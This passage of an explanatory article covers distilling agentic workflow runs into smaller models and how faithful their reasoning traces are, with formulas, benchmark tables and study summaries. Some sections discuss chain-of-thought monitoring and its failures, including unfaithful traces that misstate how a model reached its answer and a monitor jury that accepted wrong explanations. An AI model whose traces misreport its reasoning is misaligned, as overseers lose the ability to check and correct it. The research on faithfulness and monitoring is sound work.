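# Distilling reasoning from agentic workflows into fine-tuned models, and how faithful the distilled traces are

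## Distillation, agentic workflows and what faithfulness means

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The model can answer a question at once or write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call the second approach chain of thought, and the reasoning written before the answer is the trace.

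Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and costs less to run. It learns by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training to predict given target texts token by token. The teacher can also be an agentic workflow, in which one or more language models plan, call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, read the results, and check or revise their work before answering. Developers turn the workflow's runs into step-by-step text and fine-tune one model on that text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they do this to make deployment cheaper, to gain the abilities of a closed model whose internals they cannot reach, or to build an agent that improves on its own past runs.

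A student trained this way writes fluent steps of its own, but inaccuracies can arise in two places. The training text may misdescribe what the teacher workflow did, and the student's text may misdescribe how the student computes its answer. Training on a verbatim record of the workflow would eliminate the first problem but might not fix the second.

### One question in three training texts

In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) motivate their method with the question of what 100 dollars of Apple stock bought in 2010 would be worth in 2020. Answering it takes a specific fact and exact arithmetic, and small models are unreliable at both. If we use invented prices of 10 dollars a share in 2010 and 70 dollars in 2020, the right answer is 700 dollars, which a teacher model could pass on in at least three forms.

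| Form of the training text | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 700 dollars. |
| Chain of thought from memory | A share cost 10 dollars, so 100 dollars bought 10 shares. Each share is now worth 70 dollars, and 10 × 70 = 700. The answer is 700 dollars. |
| Run with a search and a calculation | Thought: I need both prices. Action: search for the two share prices. Observation: 10 dollars and 70 dollars. Thought: now I can work out the value. Action: run the code 100 / 10 * 70. Observation: 700. The answer is 700 dollars. |

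In the chain of thought from memory, the teacher model recalls both prices. A student can easily copy the style of that reasoning, but a question about another company may require prices it never learned, and Kang and colleagues note that small distilled models often make up such facts. The run with tools shows the student where to look up the prices instead.

### The two losses of naive distillation

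Fine-tuning needs a number, the loss, that falls as the student's predictions get closer to the target text. For answers alone, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,\hat{y}_i\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training questions, $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, $\hat{y}_i$ is the teacher's answer, and $f$ is the student. The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability the student assigned to each token of the teacher's answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss.

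Chain-of-thought distillation applies the same penalty to a longer target. In the notation of Kang and colleagues, the student's parameters $\theta$ should minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x,\,I_{\text{CoT}})}\;\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}\log p_S\big(y_n\mid x,\,y_{<n};\,\theta\big).$$

The teacher $p_T$ receives a question $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and an instruction $I_{\text{CoT}}$, such as "Let's think step by step". It then writes a text $y$ of $L_y$ tokens, which contains the trace followed by the answer. The student $p_S$ must predict each token $y_n$ from the question and the preceding tokens $y_{<n}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and teacher texts. In the stock example, answer-only distillation scores the student on "700 dollars", while chain-of-thought distillation also scores it on the 10 shares and the multiplication. Both are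 forms of naive distillation, which means fine-tuning on plain outputs that a teacher produced without tools or other agents.

Neither formula has a term for how the student arrives at a token. A student trained on the chain of thought has both the question and the written steps in its context when it predicts "700". It might multiply 10 by 70 as the text describes, or it might have memorised the answer to that question and write the steps only because the training texts contained steps. If two such students give the target tokens the same probabilities, they have the same loss, so fine-tuning does not directly favour the one that uses its trace.

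### What an agent does, and what several do together

An agent works in rounds. It writes a thought, takes an action, and receives an observation, and the next thought can build on what came back. The full record of a run is its trajectory. In a notation adapted from Kang and colleagues, a run of $T$ rounds is the sequence

$$\tau = (r_1,\,a_1,\,o_1,\;\; r_2,\,a_2,\,o_2,\;\; \dots,\;\; r_T,\,a_T,\,o_T),$$

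with $r$ for thoughts, $a$ for actions and $o$ for observations. The model writes the thoughts and actions, whereas the observations come from outside it: the search engine or the code interpreter produces them. Fine-tuning on such records is agent distillation, and its loss usually skips the observations, so that the student reads tool outputs without learning to write them.

Real runs are messier than the stock example. Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent that must adapt a program to a new release of a library. The agent runs the tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release has removed. It swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere and passes one targeted test, but the full test suite exposes a new fault. It then undoes the change, adds a small compatibility wrapper instead, and passes all the tests. Their formal record of a run also includes changes to the environment,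 because an action can alter files in ways that no later observation shows, and a log of everything the agent wrote and read can therefore miss part of what it did.

When several agents work on a task, the record of their work is no longer a single sequence. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) divides research workflows into planning, gathering information, managing memory and writing the answer. A planner may split a question into parts that separate agents handle in parallel, or in sequence when one part needs the result of another. In the stock example, two agents could look up the two prices at the same time, a third would have to wait for both before calculating, and a fourth might reject the result and return the task to the other agents. The student model generates one token at a time, so whoever prepares its training text has to choose an order for events that happened in parallel,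 and usually has to leave some of them out.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

The practice grew out of attempts to train a model on its own reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write a rationale (their word for a trace) and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle. The resulting model scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone.

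The model kept getting some questions wrong. For these, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for a rationale that led to it, and then removed the hint from the training text, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". Accuracy rose to 72.5%. A trace generated by a model that has already been given the answer is an answer-conditioned trace. So the gap between the training text and what the teacher did existed from the start, and it came from a deliberate step that improved accuracy.

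Hsieh and colleagues moved to a separate, much larger teacher, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and asked the student to learn two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$ is the same cross-entropy computed on the teacher's rationale and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A prefix in the input tells the student which of the two to write. With this training a student of 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM, prompted with a few examples, on one benchmark while using 80% of the available data. The student needs no rationale when it answers. If someone asks for one anyway, it comes from a separate pass and can have played no part in producing the answer. Training on traces can thus improve a student's answers even when the student writes no trace before giving them.

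Agent trajectories came into use as training data at about the same time. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned smaller models on 500 successful runs in which GPT-4 answered questions with a Google search tool. Llama-2-7B's share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. The baseline was the same model prompted to act as an agent, so the gain is evidence for fine-tuning over prompting. It doesn't show whether tool runs make better training text than plain chains of thought. In GPT-3.5, training on a mix of the two did somewhat better than training on tool runs alone (41.0% against 39.2%).

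The best-known distilled models came from naive distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers on mathematics and code. It then fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems, with no reinforcement learning for the students. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on a single try. A Qwen model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning reached 47.0%. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, so its students learned from chains of thought alone, and their results are a strong baseline for testing whether an agentic teacher adds something. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how other groups soon collected R1's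 traces on mathematics and coding problems and fine-tuned their own models on them.

### Four properties that come apart

People call a trace "good" for at least four reasons. Step correctness means that each statement in the trace is true or each operation valid, regardless of what the model computed. Fidelity to the run means that a training trace describes what the teacher workflow did. Faithfulness means that the trace a model writes reflects the process that produces its answer. Readability means that a person or another model can follow the trace.

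Faithfulness is the hardest of these terms to define. Many researchers start from the 2020 definition by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, in which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". One of the prompts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes this definition and lists two ways to fail it: writing something that is not the model's true reasoning, and leaving out something that mattered causally.

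Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into four conditions in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning rather than on some unstated motive. The trace must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. And it should be sound by the normal standards of good reasoning. The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It grants that soundness is not strictly required, because a trace can accurately report a model's bad reasoning, but then treats all four conditions as jointly necessary. Judging step correctness separately avoids this inconsistency.

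Researchers also disagree about how complete a trace must be to count as faithful. Barez and colleagues count a trace as unfaithful if it never mentions a hint in the prompt that swayed the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a written explanation compresses the underlying process and shouldn't be expected to name every influence. On that view, a trace has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, and some traces that fail a hint test are incomplete but not false. Studies that demand more completeness will therefore find more unfaithful traces.

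In practice, a training text can easily have one of these properties without another, such as correctness without fidelity. In the stock example, the workflow might first look up the wrong company and have to search again. A training text that skips the failed search would contain only true statements but still misreport the run. A verbatim record of the coding agent's run has fidelity but is not fully correct, because it includes the faulty replacement that the agent later undid.

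A model's account of its reasoning can be correct without being faithful. Barez and colleagues cite an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was prompted to explain how it had added 36 and 59, its output described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had instead combined a lookup of roughly what such numbers add up to with features for calculating the sum. The explanation came after the answer, so it is not strictly a trace. Conversely, if a student model writes "10 × 70 = 600" and answers 600 because of that line, its trace is faithful but incorrect. A trace can also be both incorrect and unfaithful when the final answer is right. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a trace gives the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs of 5 and 12 as 16, later uses the correct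 value of 13 without comment, and reaches the correct perimeter, so checking only the answer would reveal neither problem.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, solved 77.9% of the same AIME problems with traces that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek-AI later rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly. STaR shows the reverse, a readable trace that doesn't support its answer. Asked where a small dog would bark after a squirrel ran up to its home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was a tree.

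In distillation, the most important distinction is between fidelity, which is how accurately the training text records what the teacher did, and faithfulness, which is how well the student's trace reflects the way it reaches its answer. A student might train on a perfect transcript of the search and the calculation but memorise the result, and then answer 700 whatever its own search returns. Another might train on steps that a rewriting model made up afterwards, but learn to carry out those steps and rely on them, so its trace would be more faithful than the first student's even though its training text was less truthful.

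### Who relies on traces

Experts read traces to check an answer, and engineers read them to find out where a system went wrong. To estimate how often researchers rely on traces, Barez and colleagues gathered 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim or method depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. These figures are estimates because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts. Developers also reuse traces as training data, as with the many datasets built from R1, and this passes one model's habits of explanation to others.

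Some researchers also want to oversee models by having a person or a second model check their traces for signs of error or misconduct. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeats Korbak and colleagues' description of this as a "fragile opportunity" and distinguishes three ways it can fail. The trace may lack the relevant information, it may present the information in a form nobody can easily understand, or the monitor may read a clear statement and still judge wrongly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks successful monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that some providers release only a summary of the trace, and that summarising can remove the hesitation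 and self-correction a monitor would need.

Li and colleagues also tested a monitor under generous conditions. A jury of three OpenAI models labeled security analyses by DeepSeek-14B, whose name and size match one of R1's distilled students, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not occur.

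## Training a small model on the recorded run of a tool-using agent

The most direct way to use an agentic workflow as a teacher is to save its runs and fine-tune the student on them almost unedited. Kang and colleagues did this with a single tool-using agent and called the method Agent Distillation. Their students scored higher on average than students of the same size trained on ordinary chains of thought. But the agent students had a search tool and a code interpreter during the test, while the other students had at most passages retrieved in advance. The higher scores could therefore come from the tools, the training text, or both.

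### How the runs become training data

The teacher is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It works in cycles of thought, code and observation. In each cycle, it writes a short Python program, an interpreter runs the program, and the printed output becomes the next observation. The program can call one function to retrieve passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and another to submit the answer and finish.

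Kang and colleagues gave the teacher 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,000 from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. The teacher attempted each question once, and the researchers discarded every run that ended in a wrong answer, leaving about 2,000. This filter does not check the individual steps. In the stock example, it would keep a run that looked up the wrong company and then recovered, or one in which two arithmetic errors cancelled out. Other methods select or correct individual steps.

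The surviving text is a nearly verbatim record of the run. But Kang and colleagues left the teacher's worked examples of tool use out of the student's prompt, reasoning that a fine-tuned model no longer needs them.

### Which parts of the run count in the loss

The student reads the whole run, but its loss covers only the thoughts and actions:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tau\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x,\,I_{\text{agent}})}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_S\big(r_t,\,a_t\mid x,\,\tau_{<t};\,\theta\big).$$

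The instruction $I_{\text{agent}}$ replaces the "step by step" instruction of chain-of-thought distillation, and $\tau_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier rounds, including their observations. Skipping the observations in this way is called observation masking. The next table applies it to the stock question, with invented probabilities for a student partway through training.

| Part of the run | Student's probability for it | Minus the logarithm | In the loss? |
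|---|---|---|---|
| Thought: I need both prices | 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Action: search for the two share prices | 0.2 | 1.61 | Yes |
| Observation: 10 dollars and 70 dollars | 0.001 | 6.91 | No |
| Thought: now I can work out the value | 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Action: run the code 100 / 10 * 70 | 0.4 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Observation: 700 | 0.1 | 2.30 | No |
| The answer is 700 dollars | 0.9 | 0.11 | Yes |

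The masked loss is about 4.0. Without the mask it would be about 13.2, and about 70% of that would come from tool outputs, which the student never has to write. Unmasked training would therefore push the student to memorise share prices, which the search tool was meant to make unnecessary. *ReToolSQL* (2026) gives the same reason for masking in agents that query databases, because training would otherwise reward the model for memorising the rows that a query returns. That system uses reinforcement learning, but it also keeps the outputs visible to the model and excludes them only from the objective.

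Masking became standard practice without much testing. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, put it to the test by giving the observations an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\frac{S_{\text{agent}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{tool}}}{N_{\text{agent}}+\lambda\,N_{\text{tool}}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{agent}}$ is the sum of the student's negative log-probabilities for the tokens that the agent wrote, and $N_{\text{agent}}$ is the number of those tokens. $S_{\text{tool}}$ and $N_{\text{tool}}$ are the same sum and count for the tool outputs. Setting $\lambda=0$ masks the tool outputs, and $\lambda=1$ gives them the same weight as the agent's tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 runs recorded in a command-line terminal, where tool outputs made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of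 89 terminal tasks, the smaller student solved 4.5% on a single attempt with masking and 4.4% without. The larger student solved 9.2% with masking and 7.9% without.

The difference was clearer after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The smaller student then solved 5.6% of tasks if its fine-tuning had masked the outputs and 7.2% if it had not. The larger student still did better with masking when given one attempt at each task (12.3% against 11.0%), but worse when given 16 (23.6% against 27.0%). Masked fine-tuning had also left the students worse than the untrained model at predicting what the terminal would print. So masking seems harmless if training ends with fine-tuning, as it does for Kang and colleagues, but may prepare a model poorly for reinforcement learning.

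### Starting the agent with a borrowed first thought

The teacher was worse at mathematics when it worked as an agent. On the harder MATH training problems it answered 71.1% correctly with a plain chain of thought and 58.4% with tools. On HotpotQA, tools raised its accuracy from 40.9% to 59.3%. Kang and colleagues noticed that the teacher's chains of thought tended to open with a plan ("To solve this problem, we need to identify..."), whereas the agent went straight to an action ("I will calculate the sum...").

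Their remedy is the first-thought prefix. They prompt the teacher for an ordinary chain of thought, keep only its first step $y_1$, and place that step at the start of the agent's first thought. The agent then completes the thought and carries on with its run:

$$y_1\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x,\,I_{\text{CoT}}),\qquad \tau\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,\,I_{\text{agent}}).$$

With the prefix, the teacher's accuracy on the harder problems rose to 67.1%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. In the stock example, the run might now begin "To find the value of the investment, we need to identify the share price in 2010 and in 2020" and continue with the search as before. The student learns to write such openings itself and gets no prefix at test time.

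The training text is slightly less accurate as a record because the opening sentence appears as the agent's own thought, although the model wrote it under a different prompt. The inaccuracy is smaller than in STaR's answer-conditioned traces, where the model was given the answer and the training text omits that fact. Here the opening sentence was in the agent's context, and the agent continued the run from it.

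The prefix raised the students' average scores by 0.7 to 2.4 points. It helped, for example, on a problem about how far a given matrix can stretch a vector. The 3-billion-parameter student trained without the prefix computed the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the wrong quantity here, and answered 2. The student trained with it computed the singular values and correctly answered 4. The code worked as intended in both cases, so the difference was in the plan.

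The prefix led students to search less on factual questions. Kang and colleagues suspect that a planning sentence makes the student more likely to state facts from memory. Their example is the question of who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. The student trained with the prefix recalled that the founder of geometry was Euclid, searched for where Euclid lived, found an article on Euclid, Ohio, and answered Moses Cleaveland. The student trained without it looked up the founder of geometry first and then reached Alexandria. The example only partly fits their explanation, because the recalled fact was true and both students then sent the same query, "where did Euclid live". The first student lacked the biographical passage that the second had found in its extra search.

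### Choosing among several actions

Small student models often write code that fails. The second addition, self-consistent action generation, addresses this at test time without changing the training text. At each step the student samples eight thought-action pairs, and the interpreter runs all eight actions. The method discards those that cause an error and selects an action with the most common output among the rest. If two programs in the stock example crashed, five printed 700 and one printed 7,000, the method would pick one of the five. This can correct an occasional slip, but not a mistake that most of the samples share.

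The finished trace shows only the winning action and gives no sign of the vote, so it leaves out part of how the student arrived at its answer, even if every written step is accurate.

### Scores against chain-of-thought distillation

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained models of the same sizes on the same teacher's chains of thought, again without the wrong answers. A second comparison group also had passages retrieved from Wikipedia in its context, both in training and at the test. The mathematics scores count exact matches with the right answer, while a GPT-4o-mini judge graded the factual answers. These are the percentages for the 3-billion-parameter students:

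| Test | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with retrieval | Agent | Agent with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| MuSiQue | 6.4 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| Bamboogle | 34.4 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 38.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0 | 28.2 | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| MATH500 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| GSM-Hard | 56.8 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| AIME | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
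| OlymMATH | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 |

The first four tests require combining several facts, and the other four are mathematics. HotpotQA and MATH500 resemble the training questions. The agent's largest gains are on the factual tests and on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers. With both additions, the 0.5-, 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter agents matched or beat the chain-of-thought student of the next size up. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored 42.6, compared with 39.5 for the 32-billion-parameter teacher working without tools.

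On MATH500, the agent students with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 7.8 and 10.4 points below their chain-of-thought counterparts (62.2 against 72.6 at 7 billion), and they stayed behind even with both additions. The two smallest agents were level with their counterparts or slightly ahead. The teacher also lost 10 points on this test when it worked as an agent. Kang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen2.5 models had already been trained so much on such problems in plain text that a new format could only hurt their performance.

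The type of problem also matters, and a numerical tool adds little when the answer must be an exact expression. Asked for the exact value of arcsin(−1/2), the 3-billion-parameter agent ran code that correctly printed −0.5236, but then converted the decimal to 5π/6, which contradicts that output. The chain-of-thought student reached the right answer, −π/6, by reasoning without any calculation.

The contest-level results are based on few questions. AIME has 90 here, so the jump from 6.7% to 15.6% in the table means 14 correct answers instead of 6. At 1.5 billion parameters, the plain agent solved one AIME problem and the chain-of-thought student solved five. The results in the table's last column also benefit from eight samples per step, while the other students answered once. When Kang and colleagues gave the chain-of-thought student a comparable sampling budget and chose its final answers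 by vote, it extended its lead on MATH but stayed behind the agent on AIME and hardly improved on the factual questions.

### How much the tools contribute on their own

Kang and colleagues also tested untrained models, both with and without tools. Their average scores make it possible to separate some of the effects:

| Average over the eight tests | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
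| No training, no tools | 11.0 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| Chain-of-thought distillation, no tools | 13.6 | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.5 |
| No training, tools | 1.8 | 7.9 | 21.2 | 36.5 |
| Agent distillation, tools | 19.2 | 28.0 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

For the largest student, tool access added 3.3 points without any training, and training on the runs added about as much again, so prompting alone would have provided roughly half of the gain. Tool access alone can't explain the gains of the three smaller students, which did worse with tools until they were trained to use them, because the untrained models often wrote code that was wrong or that the interpreter couldn't parse.

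It is still unclear whether the smaller students learned to plan better or mainly to write valid tool calls and read the results. One could test this by taking the tools away from a trained agent and comparing it with a chain-of-thought student on equal terms, but Kang and colleagues report no such test. They concede that agent distillation "does not directly improve their core reasoning abilities".

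On HotpotQA, adding retrieved passages to chain-of-thought distillation closed between 58% and 75% of the gap to the agent, depending on the size of the student. Most of the agent's advantage on this test therefore comes from access to Wikipedia. The rest may come from searching again after reading the first results, which a fixed set of passages doesn't allow. On MuSiQue, whose questions need three facts in sequence, retrieving passages in advance didn't help the 3-billion-parameter student, and the agent scored twice as high as the student without retrieval.

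The agent students and the chain-of-thought students also trained on different mixes of questions. The filter keeps only the questions that the teacher answered correctly, and the teacher was better at facts with tools and better at mathematics without them. Judging by its success rates, the agent students trained on about 590 HotpotQA runs and 1,370 MATH runs, compared with about 410 and 1,610 for the chain-of-thought students. This difference could explain part of the agents' gain on factual tests and part of their loss on MATH500.

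The baseline was also weak. As the table shows, chain-of-thought distillation barely improved the scores of these students, which were already instruction-tuned. (At 3 billion parameters it even seems to have hurt, but that depends on an untrained HotpotQA score of 38.6, which is higher than the teacher's 36.8 and identical to the score with tools, so it may be an error in the published results.) Naive distillation was very effective for DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from some 600,000 long reasoning traces. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length without tools outperform models that combine tools with short reasoning. In its comparison, a text-only model trained by reinforcement learning scored 69.2 on AIME 2024, while a model fine-tuned on short tool runs scored 17.4. The two models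 also differ in training method, but the gap suggests that short tool runs cannot replace long reasoning on hard mathematics.

The subjects that tools help with also vary between studies. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model gained 17.6 points on HotpotQA from tools and lost 15.8 on MATH500. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025) reports nearly the reverse for a prompted Qwen model, with clear gains in mathematics and improvement on only one knowledge test. How much a tool helps evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the way the tool works, so an estimate from one setup shouldn't be applied to another.

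### Comparisons that hold the tools fixed

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It applies the same recipe to Qwen3-1.7B, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and runs generated from 18,000 HotpotQA questions. The student could search both before and after training, so tool access doesn't affect the comparison. Its HotpotQA score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 42.3 to 47.9. Scores on three similar tests rose by 2.5 to 4.3 points, but the score on LongSeAL, a harder search test, fell from 9.0 to 6.0.

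These gains are much smaller than those of Kang and colleagues, whose 1.5-billion-parameter agent went from 8.6 to 43.0 on HotpotQA. The metrics differ, and the newer model could already operate the tools before training, whereas the older one hardly could. This difference in starting points supports the view that much of the original gain came from learning to make valid tool calls.

Liu and colleagues then changed the training text but kept the same tools. The distilled student searched 1.89 times per question, compared with 3.02 for the teacher, and made facts up when it searched too little. This happened partly because the student imitated the teacher, a larger model that could skip a search when it knew a fact the student didn't. In the stock-price example, the teacher might remember the 2010 price and look up only the 2020 one. The researchers therefore dropped every run in which the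 teacher relied on its memory, such as those with phrases like "I remember". A student trained on the remaining runs scored 57.6 on HotpotQA, close to the teacher's 60.3.

This is good evidence that the choice of training text matters apart from the tools, since choosing different runs with the same tools accounted for nearly ten points. It also shows that an accurate record of the teacher's work can be poor training data, because the teacher relied partly on memory and the student did better without seeing it do so.

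Liu and colleagues also gave a Qwen3-1.7B model the evidence that the teacher had found, and reported that its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. They conclude that difficulty finding information limits small models more than weak reasoning does. The 74.7% figure is probably too high, because they used only questions that the teacher had answered correctly.

Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, reasoned that tools stay in place when a small model replaces a large one, so the small model, the student, needs to learn only what the surrounding software, the harness, can't supply. Their harness lists the available actions and warns the agent when it repeats itself. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student acts and the teacher supplies its own response at each point the student reaches. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated,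 text-based household tasks, students completed 43.1% of the tasks when trained without the harness information and 43.5% when trained with it. All of them had the harness during the test.

Just including the harness's messages in training thus added almost nothing. Choi and colleagues then prompted the same teacher for its next action with and without those messages, and trained the student to prefer the action chosen with them. The success rate rose to 57.4%. A teacher's ordinary response doesn't show which of its decisions depended on the messages, and a student may need to compare the teacher's actions with and without them to learn when they should change its decision.

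Results from models that work with images point the same way. In *S-Agent* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was given tools for spatial questions. Without training on recorded runs, the tools did not reliably help and sometimes hurt, because the model chose the wrong ones and misread noisy results. After training, the same model improved consistently. *OpenVisTool* (2026) includes a control that Kang and colleagues lack. It compares a training set of visual tool runs with a second set that has the same questions but new traces generated without tool calls. The gains came from tool use and not from fine-tuning alone. Because the questions match, a different mix of questions can't explain the gains, though the result still doesn't separate skill with tools from better reasoning in general.

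*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes something close to the missing test, in which models trained to use tools must solve competition problems without them. The models kept or improved their text-only performance on most benchmarks, so tool training need not damage ordinary reasoning, although the MATH500 results might suggest that it does. But these models already reasoned well and went through a full training recipe, so the result may not carry over to a 3-billion-parameter student fine-tuned on 2,000 runs.

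Fine-tuning on recorded runs can make very small models worse. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 students on 3,000 multi-step runs and tested them on mathematics, science and code. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score rose from 17.1 to 25.9, but the 0.6-billion-parameter student's fell from 12.2 to 9.0. Kang and colleagues' smallest student improved despite being about the same size as the latter, so size alone doesn't determine whether the training helps.

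Zhong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such training to the student's own errors. A bad call returns a misleading observation, and the student must then continue from a situation that rarely occurs in the teacher's successful runs. On-policy distillation trains the student in those situations, and it raised the two averages to 20.0 and 36.3. But the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable the further the student strays. When Zhong and colleagues gave less weight to steps where the student and teacher increasingly disagreed, the averages reached 24.2 and 43.0.

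### A chemistry workflow as the teacher

In *Verifiable Chemical Reasoning through Tool-Calling Agentic Workflow*, Gaudeau, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to chemistry, where training a model usually takes a lot of verifiable data. They built a workflow that answers chemistry questions by calling tools, so its results can be checked and developers can add more tools. They then distilled its outputs into smaller models, and describe the result as "lighter workflows that are still performant". This judgement is qualitative, and its wording suggests that it concerns the small models as parts of a workflow. It supports the claim that a smaller model can take over the work, but doesn't show what that model has learned about chemistry.

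Later chemistry systems follow a similar approach. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a strong teacher produces the runs, and the loss excludes the tool responses. The teacher chooses from a short list of relevant tools, which prevents aimless exploration but also leaves fewer examples of finding the right tool among many. *Agentic reinforcement learning empowers next-generation chemical language models for molecular design* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters can match commercial systems at using chemistry tools. Those models also had reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so their performance can't be attributed to the recorded runs alone.

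*Tooling or Not Tooling?* (2025) compared a chemistry agent with the same language models working without tools and found that the agent did not consistently perform better. Specialised tasks, such as predicting how to synthesise a compound, needed specialised tools, but exam-style questions depended more on reasoning correctly from chemical knowledge. An exam without tools would therefore come closer to measuring what a distilled chemistry model learned from the runs than a test of synthesis planning, which would mostly measure the model together with its tools.

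## Turning a multi-agent discussion or a fixed workflow into one training trace

A single agent's run is already one sequence of text, which is why Kang and colleagues could fine-tune on it almost unedited. When several agents cooperate, each has its own context, meaning the text it has read so far, and two of them may work at the same time. In a debate, for example, agent $i$ writes its contribution to round $k$ after reading the question $x$ and what the other agents wrote in the previous round:

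$$\tau_{i,k}\sim p_T\big(\cdot\mid x,\,\{\tau_{j,k-1}\}_{j\neq i}\big).$$

The student has only one context. If a developer joins the contributions into passages $m_1,\dots,m_M$, the student has to write each passage with all the earlier ones in view:

$$p_S(m_1,\dots,m_M\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}p_S(m_j\mid x,\,m_1,\dots,m_{j-1}).$$

This can change what a passage does even if its wording stays the same. Suppose that in the stock example a checking agent receives the two share prices but not the calculation, works out 700 dollars independently and reports that the result is right. A student that learns to write the same report after the calculation can copy the 700 instead of working it out again.

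MAGDi, an early method that Justin Chih-Yao Chen and colleagues published in 2024, stores a discussion as a graph, which avoids having to choose an order for the solutions. Each node is one model's solution in one round, and links connect it to the solutions that model had read. The student learns to write the correct solutions, and two further objectives use the contrast between right and wrong solutions and the structure of the graph.

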